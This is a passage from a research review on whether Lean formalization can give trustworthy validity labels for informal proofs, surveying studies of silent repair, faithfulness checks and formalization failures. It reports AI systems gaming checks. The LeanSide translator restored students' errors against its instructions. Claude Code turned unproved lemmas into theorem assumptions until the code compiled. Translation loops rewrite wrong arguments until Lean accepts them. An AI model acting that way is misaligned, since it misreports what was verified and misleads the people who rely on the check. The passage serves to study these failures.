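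If the same model checks the statements and grades the proofs, it might overlook the same condition both times. Its grading mistake would then agree with the label and be counted as correct. Using different models reduces this risk, but the near-identical verdicts of GPT-5.2 and Gemini suggest that some risk remains.

Researchers who publish a grader's score should therefore also publish their faithfulness check's accepted-error rate and the share of faithful statements it rejects. They should measure both on a sample from the same translator and the same kind of mathematics, because rates from undergraduate exercises may not hold for research papers. They should also say who labelled the sample, since a rate based on another model's labels may only show that two models misread the same text.

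## Does a compiled formal proof show that the informal argument was right?

If its Lean statement is faithful, a compiled formal proof shows that the theorem is true, but not that the informal argument was right. A true theorem can have a faulty written proof, and a grader judges the written proof.

### A wrong proof that compiles

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a short example. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The written proof goes roughly like this:

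> The polynomial has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². Both factors are at least 0 when x ≥ −1, so p(x) ≥ 0.

The theorem is true, but both sentences of the proof are wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, while the claimed product equals −1. The factor x − 1 is also negative for every x below 1. The double root is at 1, so the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1).

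Bastounis and colleagues gave the faulty proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model found the correct roots and returned a correct proof. A repaired version can be as short as this:

```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
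```

The second line contains the silent repair. A faithful translation would have `(x - 1) * (x + 1)^2` there, and `ring` would fail.

A pipeline that relies on the compiled version will count a correct rejection of the written proof as a false reject, and will count acceptance by a grader who missed both mistakes as correct. Silent repair therefore biases the measured accuracy against careful graders and in favor of lenient ones.

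A translator can also replace a sound argument with a different one. Another example from Bastounis and colleagues is the theorem that the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is at least 0 for every real symmetric matrix A. The written proof diagonalizes A, which turns the trace into a sum of squared eigenvalues. The model's Lean proof instead uses the symmetry of A to write the trace as the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. The label "valid" is correct here only because the written proof happened to be sound, since the same Lean proof would have compiled even if the diagonalization had contained a mistake.

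### Why translators repair proofs

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In one, the theorem already has a faithful Lean statement, and a model turns an informal proof into Lean code. The model succeeds if the code compiles without `sorry` or extra axioms. In the other, a model must translate a whole text, including its definitions, intermediate results and how they depend on each other. If the purpose is to validate the written proofs, the Lean proofs must also follow them. Only this harder task can show whether a written argument is right.

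Most systems for the easier task revise the Lean proof after each error message until Lean accepts it. This loop does not compare the accepted proof with the informal one.

This is especially harmful when the informal proof is wrong. A faithful translation of a false step will never compile, so the loop can succeed only if the model changes the argument. The better the model is at proving theorems, the more often it will find a change that works. LeanPRM avoided this by withholding Lean's feedback from its model.

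The harder task has gone badly at least once. Bastounis and colleagues describe Meta's announcement in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into around 500,000 lines of Lean. Other models did most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean users soon found serious problems. One user examined a book in which Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements, and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error.

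### The Navier–Stokes proof

Bastounis and colleagues also examined a much more important case, OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published a paper and Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues do not dispute that the Lean code proves the theorem, but they found two places where it does not confirm the argument in the paper.

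The first mismatch is in a lemma about solving the equation Nφ = F, where N is a fixed combination of derivatives and F is a periodic function of two variables. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution φ by the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 derivatives of F, so it is weaker.

In the paper's argument, F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of its waves falls at least as fast as |k| to the power −(m + 4). Solving the equation raises this exponent by one, and taking m derivatives of the solution raises it by m more, which leaves |k|⁻³. In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite for any exponent below −2, so |k|⁻³ is enough. The Lean proof needs the extra derivative because it uses an auxiliary result that leaves an exponent of −4, a faster decay than the sum requires. The paper's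 step therefore looks sound, but Lean has not checked it.

The second mismatch is in the proof that two solutions of the same problem must have the same velocity. Both versions bound a term that involves the pressure. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on the gradient of that difference, which measures how steeply it varies in space, and the paper's bound does not follow from it. The paper cites a textbook theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof uses a more elementary fact about them and an inequality that involves the gradient.

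Neither mismatch shows a mistake in the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether its argument is correct. But the code cannot show whether a referee judged these two steps correctly.

Finding such mismatches now takes less effort. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra to compare each passage with the code, it described the discrepancy in a little over three minutes. They called confirming the result by hand "delicate and highly time consuming".

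### Does undecidability rule out faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful autoformalization is harder than any computational problem. They start by imagining a textbook that lists polynomials with integer coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ. The author picks one polynomial p from the list and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

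The identity is trivial, but r may not exist. If the equation has a solution for every n, there is no smallest n without one. Bastounis and colleagues say that a faithful translator must decline to translate the remark in that case, so it has to determine whether N exists.

They prove that no algorithm can determine this for every polynomial on the list when k is at least 9. The proof uses a known way to encode computer programs as polynomials, so that the equation has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Deciding that for every program is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program halts on one given input. Definitions with more layers of "for every" and "there exists" lead to problems of any finite level of difficulty.

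They also show how a careless translation can hide the problem. Take p = x₁ + x₂ − n. For every n, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution, so N does not exist. But a translator can define N with Mathlib's `sInf`, which returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. N is then 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on ordinary texts. It shows that no single method works for every polynomial in an infinite family, but for a particular polynomial such as x₁ + x₂ − n, a one-line argument is enough. Similarly, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. Authors also usually show that an object exists before they use it, and if they don't, a grader can flag the omission.

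The theorem also assumes that the translator always either gives a faithful translation or states that none is possible. A labelling pipeline can instead leave a proof unlabelled when the result is uncertain, which lowers its coverage but doesn't make its labels wrong.

A translator may not need to know whether N exists. Mathlib's `Nat.find` also returns the smallest natural number with a given property, but it requires a proof that such a number exists. The translator can use `Nat.find` and write `sorry` in place of that proof, so the Lean version has the same gap as the textbook, but visibly. This moves the difficulty from translating to proving, where nobody expects a method that always succeeds. Bastounis and colleagues would want the translator to refuse if N does not exist, but a visible gap is more useful than a refusal for checking a grader.

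How often translators actually change an argument is a matter for experiments.

### How often students' errors disappear

Guo and colleagues measured this for LeanSide, their system for giving undergraduates feedback on proofs. They collected 137 proofs, including revised attempts at the same problems, in 23 sessions with students from a linear algebra course. Two researchers who knew the course material judged each step and its Lean translation, and the instructor settled disagreements.

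| Experts' verdict on the step | Number of steps | Unfaithful translations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 (2%) |
| Incorrect | 117 | 22 (19%) |

Translations of incorrect steps were about eleven times as likely to be unfaithful as translations of correct steps. In 12 of the 22 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose and so multiplying two matrices with mismatched dimensions. Mathlib's matrix product cannot express such a multiplication, so the translation did not compile. When the system sent back the error message, the model restored the transpose, even though its instructions told it to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong.

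These repairs happened while the model was translating each step's claim, before it tried to prove anything, so a pipeline can't prevent silent repair just by restricting the prover. When a step makes no sense in Lean because its objects have incompatible types, the pipeline should record the failure instead of retrying until the step compiles.

The other main cause was vague wording. When a student wrote something ambiguous or trivial, the model sometimes turned it into a stronger claim than the student had made.

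Guo and colleagues also report results for 137 whole proofs. The experts judged 56 fully correct, found at least one error in 57, and judged the other 24 incomplete but otherwise correct. LeanSide marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete, so it failed to pass 27% of them. If researchers used LeanSide's verdicts as formal labels, a grader who rightly accepted those 15 proofs would seem to have made 15 false accepts.

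LeanSide was much more accurate on individual steps. Of the 1,020 correct steps with faithful translations, it judged only 40 (4%) to be wrong. But the proofs had more than eight steps on average, and one misjudged step is enough to make the verdict on a whole proof wrong. Common causes of misjudged steps were that the system's prover could not handle an unusual approach, or that the student had not said what kind of object a new variable was.

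LeanSide rarely made the opposite mistake. It accepted only one incorrect step that it had translated faithfully, which it never checked because it had misclassified the step as a repetition of a known fact. Guo and colleagues say that it seldom passed an entire faulty proof, even though it repaired some of the incorrect steps. One reason may be that the 57 faulty proofs had about two incorrect steps each, so a proof could still fail after the system had repaired one of them. If a proof had only one small error, repairing it could let the whole proof pass.

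Students could often tell when LeanSide had mistranslated their proof steps into Lean. LeanSide translates the Lean version of each step back into English, using a model that is not given the student's words. Students judged whether this English version matched what they meant, and they agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps and 87% of the faithful ones. This check is harder to arrange for a large set of proofs written by models, because there is no human author to ask.

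An earlier system from the same group gives weak evidence that how a proof is divided up also matters. In *LeanTutor* (2026), Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to translate simple proofs about natural numbers, some made incorrect by deleting a step. When the model translated a whole proof at once, it succeeded on 26.7% of the correct proofs and 21.9% of the incorrect ones. When it translated one step at a time, it succeeded on 18.0% of the correct proofs and 30.1% of the incorrect ones. We would expect this pattern if a model that sees the whole argument tends to fill its gaps, but the samples were small and the margins of error overlap.

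### What happens to planted errors

Students' mistakes are hard to control, so Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) introduced mistakes deliberately in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*. They took 744 problems with informal proofs from miniF2F and MATH-500 and changed the texts in two ways.

For the global edits, two language models each rewrote every theorem and proof twice, once in free prose and once as numbered steps, without changing the mathematics. A good translator should therefore do equally well on all the versions.

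Their local edits changed one detail, often making the proof wrong:

- A number edit replaced one number with another. For example, "from 2x + 3 = 17 we get 2x = 14" might become "we get 2x = 16".
- A symbol edit reversed a relation or an operation, such as ≤ to ≥ or + to −.
- A step deletion removed the justification for a claim but kept the claim.

A faithful translator should copy the planted error into Lean, even if the result doesn't compile. Gui and colleagues used a language model to decide whether each translation kept the error or reverted to the original. They set aside translations that did neither, such as those where a single tactic finished the proof without mentioning the edited number.

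The table shows how often four of the seven models they tested followed edits to the proof, averaged over the two problem collections.

| Model | Number and symbol edits followed | Deleted justifications left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 29% |
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 6% | 51% |
| ProofFlow | 26% | 31% |
| ProofBridge | 42% | 21% |

The five models not built to translate proofs, including Gemini and Kimina-Prover, preserved number and symbol edits only 6.3% of the time on average. Even ProofFlow and ProofBridge, which were built to translate proofs, undid most of these edits. In one case, the edited proof rewrote 4 as 5², but ProofBridge wrote 4 = 2².

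Kimina-Prover's 51% is misleading because about two thirds of those translations left the proof empty. Excluding the empty proofs, its figure is about 26%. The column on deleted justifications is harder to interpret than the other one because Gui and colleagues counted a translation as reverting even if it proved the claim with one routine tactic. Many human graders would not object to a gap that small.

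Every model followed edits to the theorem's statement more often than edits to its proof. For number edits on miniF2F, ProofBridge followed 79% of those made to the statement and 39% of those made to the proof. A changed number in a proof conflicts with the statement and with the other steps, and the models tended to resolve the conflict by writing a proof that works.

The global edits also affected translation accuracy. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B produced a fully correct translation for 1.2% of the original miniF2F texts but 12.7% of those in one paraphrased style. ProofBridge beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original texts but lost to it on all four paraphrases. Whether a sound proof gets a label can therefore depend on how its author writes.

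These results probably overstate how often a careful pipeline would repair errors. The prompt asked for Lean code that compiles, and a faithful translation of a false step cannot compile. Most of the models were small, and much stronger ones have come out since. But a stronger model is also better at finding the correct proof, so it might repair more errors unless its instructions and checks prevent this.

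The contrast with LeanSide suggests that a pipeline's design matters a great deal. LeanSide's translator was unfaithful to 19% of incorrect steps, while most of the models in this study reverted more than 90% of number and symbol edits. These figures are not directly comparable because the mistakes and models were different, but LeanSide translates each step as a separate claim before proving anything, and it instructs its translator to keep the student's errors.

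### Translating the structure of a proof

*ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) makes it harder for a prover to bypass the written argument. It first builds a graph of the informal proof in which each step points to the earlier facts it relies on. It then turns each step into a separate Lean lemma whose only assumptions are those facts. Finally, a theorem-proving model tries to prove the lemmas one by one.

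This automates the restriction from the earlier n² − 1 example, where the last step could use only divisibility by 4 and by 2. When ProofFlow cannot prove a lemma, it tries to prove the lemma's negation. A proof of the negation suggests that the written step is wrong or imprecise.

Cabral and colleagues tested the system on 184 undergraduate problems. Their measure, ProofScore, is the average score over all steps. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1 for faithfulness, or 0 if its Lean code fails to compile or relies on the wrong earlier facts.

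| Method | ProofScore |
|---|---|
| ProofFlow | 0.545 |
| ProofFlow with all earlier facts available to each step | 0.417 |
| Translating the whole proof at once | 0.123 |
| Translating step by step into tactics | 0.072 |

The comparison between the first two rows favours the full system because Cabral and colleagues assume that any version that enforces the graph always relies on the right facts. Such a version cannot lose points for structure, even though a language model drew the graph. The low scores in the last two rows are partly due to code that did not compile. Even with the full system, every step compiled in only 37.5% of the proofs.

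Restricting the assumptions doesn't help if the translator has already changed the claim. In ProofFlow, one model rewrites each step as a self-contained statement and another translates it into Lean, and either can correct a mistake in the step. This may be why ProofFlow still reverted about three quarters of the number and symbol edits that Gui and colleagues planted. However, they ran it with different models from those in the original tests.

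*ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) relies on examples instead. It trains a small model on 38,951 pairs of informal and Lean proofs, then gives it five existing Lean proofs with a similar structure each time it translates a new proof. If the output fails to compile or a model judge rates the theorem's statement unfaithful, the model tries again, up to five times.

This check covers only the statement and does not penalize a translation that replaces the argument, so ProofBridge has the same weakness as the loop Bastounis and colleagues describe. With 32 attempts per problem on miniF2F, at least one translation compiled for about 95% of the problems. For 63%, at least one translation both compiled and had a statement provably equivalent to the reference. Neither figure measures how many of the Lean proofs followed the informal ones.

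Training a model to translate proofs, rather than only to find them, does seem to make it copy them more closely. Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B followed 6% of the number and symbol edits, and ProofBridge, which is the same model after further training on pairs of proofs, followed 42%. Gui and colleagues tested ProofBridge without the retrieved examples, so these cannot explain the gain. The training did not make the model any better at leaving out deleted justifications.

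### Checking one inference at a time

FaithSieve, the Lean-assisted grader by Wang and colleagues, applies Lean only to small parts of a proof. They note that Lean can miss a mistake when the formal statement means something different from the informal step, or when it covers too much of the proof at once. For example, if a proof derives b from a and then c from b, a formal proof that a implies c does not show that either step is right.

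FaithSieve therefore splits each written step into single inferences and records which facts are available and what remains to be proved before and after each one. A language model marks the suspicious inferences, and the system turns each one into an explicit claim, called an obligation, that depends on the type of inference. For a split into cases, for example, the obligation is that the cases cover every possibility. If a step both introduces a new fact and uses it to simplify the goal, it gets two obligations, so that the proof can't rely on the new fact before it has been checked.

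Before Lean's verdict on an obligation counts, its Lean statement must pass a test of faithfulness. A model scores how well the statement preserves the assumptions (P), the conclusion (C) and the overall meaning (H), each from 0 to 1. The combined score is:

S = √(P × C) × H

If any of the three is 0, the combined score is 0. A partial failure lowers it only moderately. For example, if the translation drops one of three assumptions and everything else is perfect, P is 2/3 and S is about 0.82. FaithSieve therefore also rejects a statement if a critical part scores too low, whatever the combined score.

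The system then tries to prove the obligation or, if the inference looks wrong, to refute it. A timeout or a failed faithfulness test counts as inconclusive. In the faulty proof about x³ − x² − x + 1, one obligation would be that the polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². Setting x = 0 refutes this equation, even though the theorem is true.

To see which parts of FaithSieve matter, Wang and colleagues removed some of them and ran it with GPT-5.4 on the 350 olympiad problems mentioned earlier. The table shows how often each version found the first faulty step or recognized that there was none.

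| Version | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Full FaithSieve | 81.43% |
| Single inferences, but no formal checks | 73.43% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 72.29% |
| Weaker faithfulness test | 70.86% |
| Whole steps instead of single inferences | 60.86% |

Splitting the proof into single inferences helped little without formal checks, and formal checks helped only when they applied to single inferences and had to pass the full faithfulness test. Without either safeguard, the system did worse than GPT-5.4 without Lean.

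FaithSieve's verdicts cannot be used directly as formal labels, because a language model weighs the evidence and decides when there is no clear refutation. A labelling pipeline could still use its method by translating every inference into Lean before the prover starts and forbidding later changes to the translations.

Researchers can also measure how often their own pipeline repairs errors by planting mistakes in proofs they know to be sound, as Gui and colleagues did. If the pipeline labels 10 of 100 altered proofs "valid", it probably gives that label to a similar share of the other proofs that contain comparable errors. The planted mistakes should resemble those found in real proofs, since a missing transpose may be much easier to repair than a wrong idea.

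## What does it mean when a proof fails to formalize?

A failed formalization is weak evidence that a proof is wrong, because the pipeline can fail at any point from reading the theorem to checking the last step, and a mathematical error is only one possible cause.

### Causes in pipeline order

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues publish an attempt to prove that if d divides n, then 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1. The written proof sets n = dk and uses the fact that x − y divides xᵏ − yᵏ, with x = 2ᵈ and y = 1. The proof is sound, but Lean stopped because the code cited that fact in a form that the installed version of Mathlib did not accept. The table uses the same theorem to illustrate the possible causes. Its examples are invented, except for the missing library fact.

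| Cause | Example | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| No translation | The model's output contains no usable Lean code | Translator |
| Type error | The hypothesis is `(h : d / n)`, a number where Lean needs a claim | Translator |
| Missing library fact | The code cites a fact that Mathlib lacks or has under another name | Translator or Mathlib |
| Misused tactic | The code relies on `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, to handle powers | Translator or prover |
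| Search out of time | The prover reaches its limit before it finds the fact about xᵏ − yᵏ | Prover |
| False formal statement | The goal is `2^n - 1 ∣ 2^d - 1`, which fails for d = 1 and n = 2 | Translator |
| Error in the mathematics | The written proof claims that x − y divides xᵏ + yᵏ | Written proof |

Only the last row justifies the label "invalid". The others are incidental failures, and any of them can happen to a sound proof.

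Theorem-proving models often fail in the middle rows even when they have the right idea. *MathAdv* (2026) describes many failed proofs that begin reasonably and then break because the model left out a step, chose an unsuitable tactic or cited a lemma that does not exist. In a sample of failures by three models on *MA-ProofBench* (2026), a benchmark in mathematical analysis, the main causes were invented library facts and unfinished proofs.

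False formal statements are harder to recognize, because the prover never succeeds. The system in *M2F* (2026) failed to automatically solve four problems in the FATE-H benchmark. One of the four had an inconsistent Lean statement that nobody could have proved, and GPT-5.2 Pro had missed the fault when checking the statement's meaning.

A failed formalization can also reveal a real error. In *Beyond the Library* (2026), a system could not formalize a counting argument from a published paper. Explicit counterexamples showed that the failure came from a lemma that was false as stated.

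### How often the failed steps were sound

LeanPRM's labels depend on where a model's Lean code first fails, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had to separate these causes. The model that reviewed each failure assigned it to one of ten classes. Six classes cover mathematical errors, such as a missing case or a wrong example. The other four cover formalization errors: a lemma applied where its formal conditions do not hold, a substitution in the wrong direction, a tactic used on a goal it cannot prove, and a class for everything else.

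Two audits tested the labels, both with Claude Opus 5 as the only judge. In the first, Opus 5 read 100 proofs without seeing their labels and gave a usable answer for 99. It disagreed with the label on 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct. Of the 47 labelled incorrect, it found an error in 27 and none in the other 20. Proofs that failed in Lean were therefore much more likely to contain an error, but if Opus 5 was right, labelling every failure "invalid" would have been wrong about four times in ten.

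In the second audit, Opus 5 judged individual flagged steps, 30 from each of six classes, assuming that all earlier steps were correct. It counted a step as sound if the step was true and a strong grader would accept its justification.

| Class of failure | Kind | Steps judged sound |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rewrite direction | Formalization | 28 of 30 (93%) |
| Theorem misapplication | Formalization | 26 of 30 (87%) |
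| Other | Formalization | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| Automation misuse | Formalization | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| Unjustified assumption | Mathematical | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Invalid inequality bound | Mathematical | 13 of 30 (43%) |

The four formalization classes made up 35.8% of all incorrect attempts, and the researchers removed them from the dataset. They kept the mathematical classes, although Opus 5 considered 13 of the 30 steps sound in each of the two largest. They think most of these steps were correct, but their Lean code failed for formal reasons and the reviewing model put them in the wrong class.

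The reviewing model's instructions make this mistake easy. The model may correct a syntax error or a renamed lemma once, but it may not swap tactics or add a hint. If the code still cannot compile without new mathematics, the model has to record an error in the reasoning. It can therefore give a true step a label such as "unjustified assumption" because the tactic was too weak.

The two largest mathematical classes account for about half of the remaining incorrect proofs. If 43% of their flagged steps are sound, then about 22% of all remaining incorrect proofs have their first "error" at a sound step, even if the four unaudited mathematical classes contain no such cases. If those classes are equally unreliable, the figure is 43%. Some of these proofs may contain a real error later, so the proof's overall label can still be right.

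LeanPRM-Bench has 100 incorrect proofs, so a similar mix there would mean 22 to 43 disputed labels. As a grader, Opus 5 differed from the labels on about 39 of the benchmark's 200 proofs, so faulty labels could explain much of its apparent error rate. But Opus 5 also did the audit, and its verdicts may simply be consistent with each other. The samples are also small, so a result of 13 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 61%. Mathematicians would have to repeat the audit to settle the matter.

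### Measuring how much Lean has resolved

Bourigault and colleagues studied failures on competition problems whose correct final answers are known. They kept 378 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 solutions to each. A second model of the same size then translated the most common answers into Lean statements, which they tried to prove with a fixed set of standard tactics. Each distinct answer received the best status that any of its translations reached.

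| Status | Meaning | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unformalized | There is no usable translation | 741 (53%) |
| Ill-typed | Lean rejects the statement | 251 (18%) |
| Typechecked | Lean accepts the statement, but the search finds no proof | 271 (19%) |
| Timeout | Lean accepts the statement, but the search exceeds its limit | 0 |
| Proved | The kernel accepts a proof | 140 (10%) |

For 992 (79%) of the 1,263 answers without a proof, Lean never received a well-formed claim to test. The pipeline may never have tried some of the unformalized answers, since it translated at most four per problem.

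To describe how much of a problem Lean has resolved, Bourigault and colleagues weight each answer by its popularity. Let Q be the share of the 32 solutions that end in a given answer. They define three measures:

- Typed coverage is the sum of Q over the answers with a well-formed Lean statement.
- Proved coverage is the sum of Q over the answers with a Lean proof.
- The formal margin is Q for the most common proved answer minus Q for the most common unproved one.

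One problem asks for the side length of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the parabola x² = 8y. Of the 32 solutions, 28 gave the correct answer, 16√3, but its translation was ill-typed. One solution gave 16, and Lean proved the supposed translation of that answer, which was the identity 16 = 16. Anyone who accepted the proved answer and rejected the unproved one would accept a wrong answer and reject the correct one. Proved coverage is 1/32, or 0.03, and the margin is 1/32 − 28/32, or −0.84.

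The most common proved answer was correct for 96% of the 85 problems with proved coverage of at least 0.75. When coverage was below 0.25, it was correct only 20% of the time, but that figure comes from only about 10 problems because Lean proved no answer for most of the 283 in that range.

The popularity of answers also explains much of the contrast. High proved coverage means that most of the 32 solutions ended in an answer that Lean proved, and a popular answer is usually right even without Lean. The most common answer was correct for 91% of the problems. A rule that accepted answers on popularity alone, and abstained when the solutions disagreed too much, kept 89% of the problems and was right on 97% of those.

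Many of the proofs also had little to do with the problem. An automatic check classed 74% of the 314 proved statements as true and non-trivial, but when one person read a sample of 45 statements, many of the non-trivial ones were irrelevant to the problem. For example, a problem whose answer is 129 was translated as only the claim that some number greater than 125 equals 129. From this sample, Bourigault and colleagues estimate that about 43% of the proved statements were faithful. The estimate is rough because it relies on one annotator and few examples.

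These numbers are for small models and final answers, so they are a poor guide to how often a current pipeline would fail on whole proofs.

### Why the formal record cannot settle an unresolved case

Bourigault and colleagues also prove a proposition about what such a pipeline can guarantee. Suppose that Lean has proved one answer to a problem, while a different answer remains unresolved: Lean has neither proved nor refuted it, nor shown that the two are equivalent. There are two possibilities:

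1. The proved answer is correct, and the other is wrong.
2. The unresolved answer is correct, and the proved statement was a mistranslation.

The statements, proofs and error messages in the formal record are identical in both cases. Any rule that uses only this record must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong in one of them.

If the pipeline neither formalizes nor refutes a graded proof, the record can look the same whether a valid proof needed a fact missing from the library or an invalid proof failed because of its mistake. Labelling the proof "invalid" assumes the second explanation. This assumption inflates the grader's measured false accept rate and can hide its false rejects.

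The proposition concerns individual cases. Over many proofs, failures carry information, as LeanPRM's first audit suggests. But to convert a failure into a probability, researchers need some proofs whose validity they know from another source. Under the proposition, they can also leave the case open, resolve it with more formal work, or use information from outside the formal record.

### Abstaining

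The simplest policy is to leave the proof unlabeled, which lowers coverage. Bourigault and colleagues tried a strict version called CovCal, which accepts a proved answer only if typed coverage, proved coverage and the margin all exceed set thresholds. A statistical test on separate problems must also show, with 95% confidence, that at most 15% of the answers accepted with those thresholds are wrong.

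With the original translator, the more conservative version of this test accepted nothing in any of 20 random splits of the data. The researchers then replaced the translator with Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model of similar size trained for theorem proving. The share of problems with at least one proved answer rose from 28% to 79%. The test succeeded in 17 of the 20 splits, and the rule accepted about 48% of the problems with 98% accuracy. With the 32-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover, only 64% of problems had at least one proved answer, because the fixed set of tactics could prove fewer of its statements.

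Abstaining can keep the labels accurate, but it discarded about half of the problems even with the better translator. A better translator recovers many problems that would otherwise be discarded, but more parameters alone may not help.

### Repairing and retrying

Trying again can fix an incidental failure, and it mainly takes computing time. Giving up too early discards proofs that could have been formalized, but long searches yield little for the time they take. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*, Ilin (2026) reports on 220 submissions to Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem prover, during the formalization of a theorem about charged plasma.

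| Result | Submissions | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 111 | 9 minutes |
| Disproved | 28 | 29 minutes |
| Returned unfinished | 66 | 5.6 hours |
| Failed or never started | 15 | not reported |

Most successful formalizations finished quickly, so a time limit of an hour or two would probably have lost few of them and saved most of the time spent on the unfinished ones.

The greater danger is that a retry changes the claim. Ilin used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write the Lean code, and when it could not prove a lemma, it tended to add the lemma to the theorem's assumptions. The code compiled, but within a few days the main theorem had 42 assumptions. Ilin repeatedly told it to prove such facts or leave a visible `sorry`, and the final version had 12. In a labelling pipeline, the same habit would turn an unproved step into an assumption, and the pipeline would label the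 proof "valid".

To prevent this, researchers can fix the meaning of each claim before the prover starts. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) describes software that translates the proofs in statistics papers into Lean. The software compares each formal statement with the paper and stores a fingerprint of the statement, so that any later change is visible. FaithSieve, the grader by Wang and colleagues, allows revisions but repeats the faithfulness test after each one. LeanPRM is stricter and allows only a single syntax patch, which may explain why many sound steps in the audit stayed labelled as errors.

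### Trying to prove the negation

When a proof search fails, the pipeline can try to prove that the claim is false. A disproof is much better evidence than a timeout. In Ilin's project, 28 of the 109 submissions that Aristotle did not prove ended in a disproof.

But a disproof shows only that the formal statement is false. Many of Aristotle's disproofs exposed mistakes in the Lean version, such as missing hypotheses. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) use the term "error induction" for cases where a valid step becomes a false formal statement. The pipeline in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) allows for this by sending every statement with a counterexample to a faithfulness review. *Maestro* (2026), another system for formal proofs, accepts a claim that a statement is false only if it comes with a compiled proof of the exact negation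 or a faithful compiled counterexample. It overturns the claim if the proposed counterexample is invalid, and records the remaining cases as inconclusive.

The search can also miss real errors, because the translator may have removed them. In one example from Cornish and colleagues, a step assumes that 3ˣ = 5, and the researchers had made the step false by changing a 45 in it to 51. The translating model, Kimina, declared x a natural number instead of a real number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption became impossible and the false step became provable.

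KAPPA combines the search with a review. Its prover stops at any step it cannot justify, and another agent looks for a counterexample. A short demonstration paper claims that x² ≥ x for every real x, on the grounds that x and x − 1 always have the same sign. The agent refuted this in Lean with x = 1/2. KAPPA recorded an error only after a further agent confirmed that the refuted statement was the paper's claim and not a stronger one. If KAPPA cannot reach a conclusion, it returns "unfinished", which does not count against the paper.

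She and Wang tested KAPPA on the uncorrected versions of three published papers that their authors later corrected. In all three, it located the error at the step identified in the correction. One paper calls a corollary a direct consequence of a theorem, but the theorem requires a certain bound. KAPPA proved in Lean that, in the family of cases the corollary covers, the bound fails exactly when a parameter β lies between 2 and log₂ 6 (about 2.58). The authors' correction, posted seven years after the paper, gives the same range. Three papers are too few to estimate how often the method misses an error, but these cases show how a failed step can justify an "invalid" label.

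If a step is true but the reason given for it is inadequate, the error can't be confirmed by proving the step's negation. KAPPA can record such a gap after a second agent has reviewed the reasoning, but the label then depends on a model's reading of the argument, which the formal check was supposed to avoid.

### Sending the case to an expert

An expert can judge cases that Lean cannot, including true steps supported by bad reasons. Having the expert complete the formalization usually takes too much time. Formalizing one statistics paper can take a specialist weeks, according to an estimate by She and Wang, and Ilin spent about 50 hours supervising the plasma project even though AI systems wrote all the code.

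Reading the informal proof takes much less time, and the expert can begin at the step where the pipeline stopped. At 45 minutes per proof, the rate in the QEDBench study, marking 300 unresolved proofs would take 225 hours, while a sample of 60 would take 45 hours. The sample has to be random, because experts who choose the proofs that look easiest to judge will learn little about the rest. They should also not see the grader's verdict or Lean's error message before they decide, since either could influence their judgment.

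## Which mathematics is left out, and how does that bias the result?

Even if every formal label were correct, a grader's score would measure its accuracy only on the proofs that have labels. These proofs tend to be short, explicit and about objects that Mathlib already defines. They are probably also easier to grade, so the score probably overstates the grader's accuracy on mathematics as a whole. This is a conjecture, because testing it would require reliable verdicts on the proofs that have no formal label.

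The effect could be large. Suppose a pipeline labels 60% of a set of proofs, and a grader misjudges 10% of the labelled proofs and 30% of the others. The grader's error rate on the whole set is 18%, but the researchers would measure it as 10%.

### Which proofs drop out

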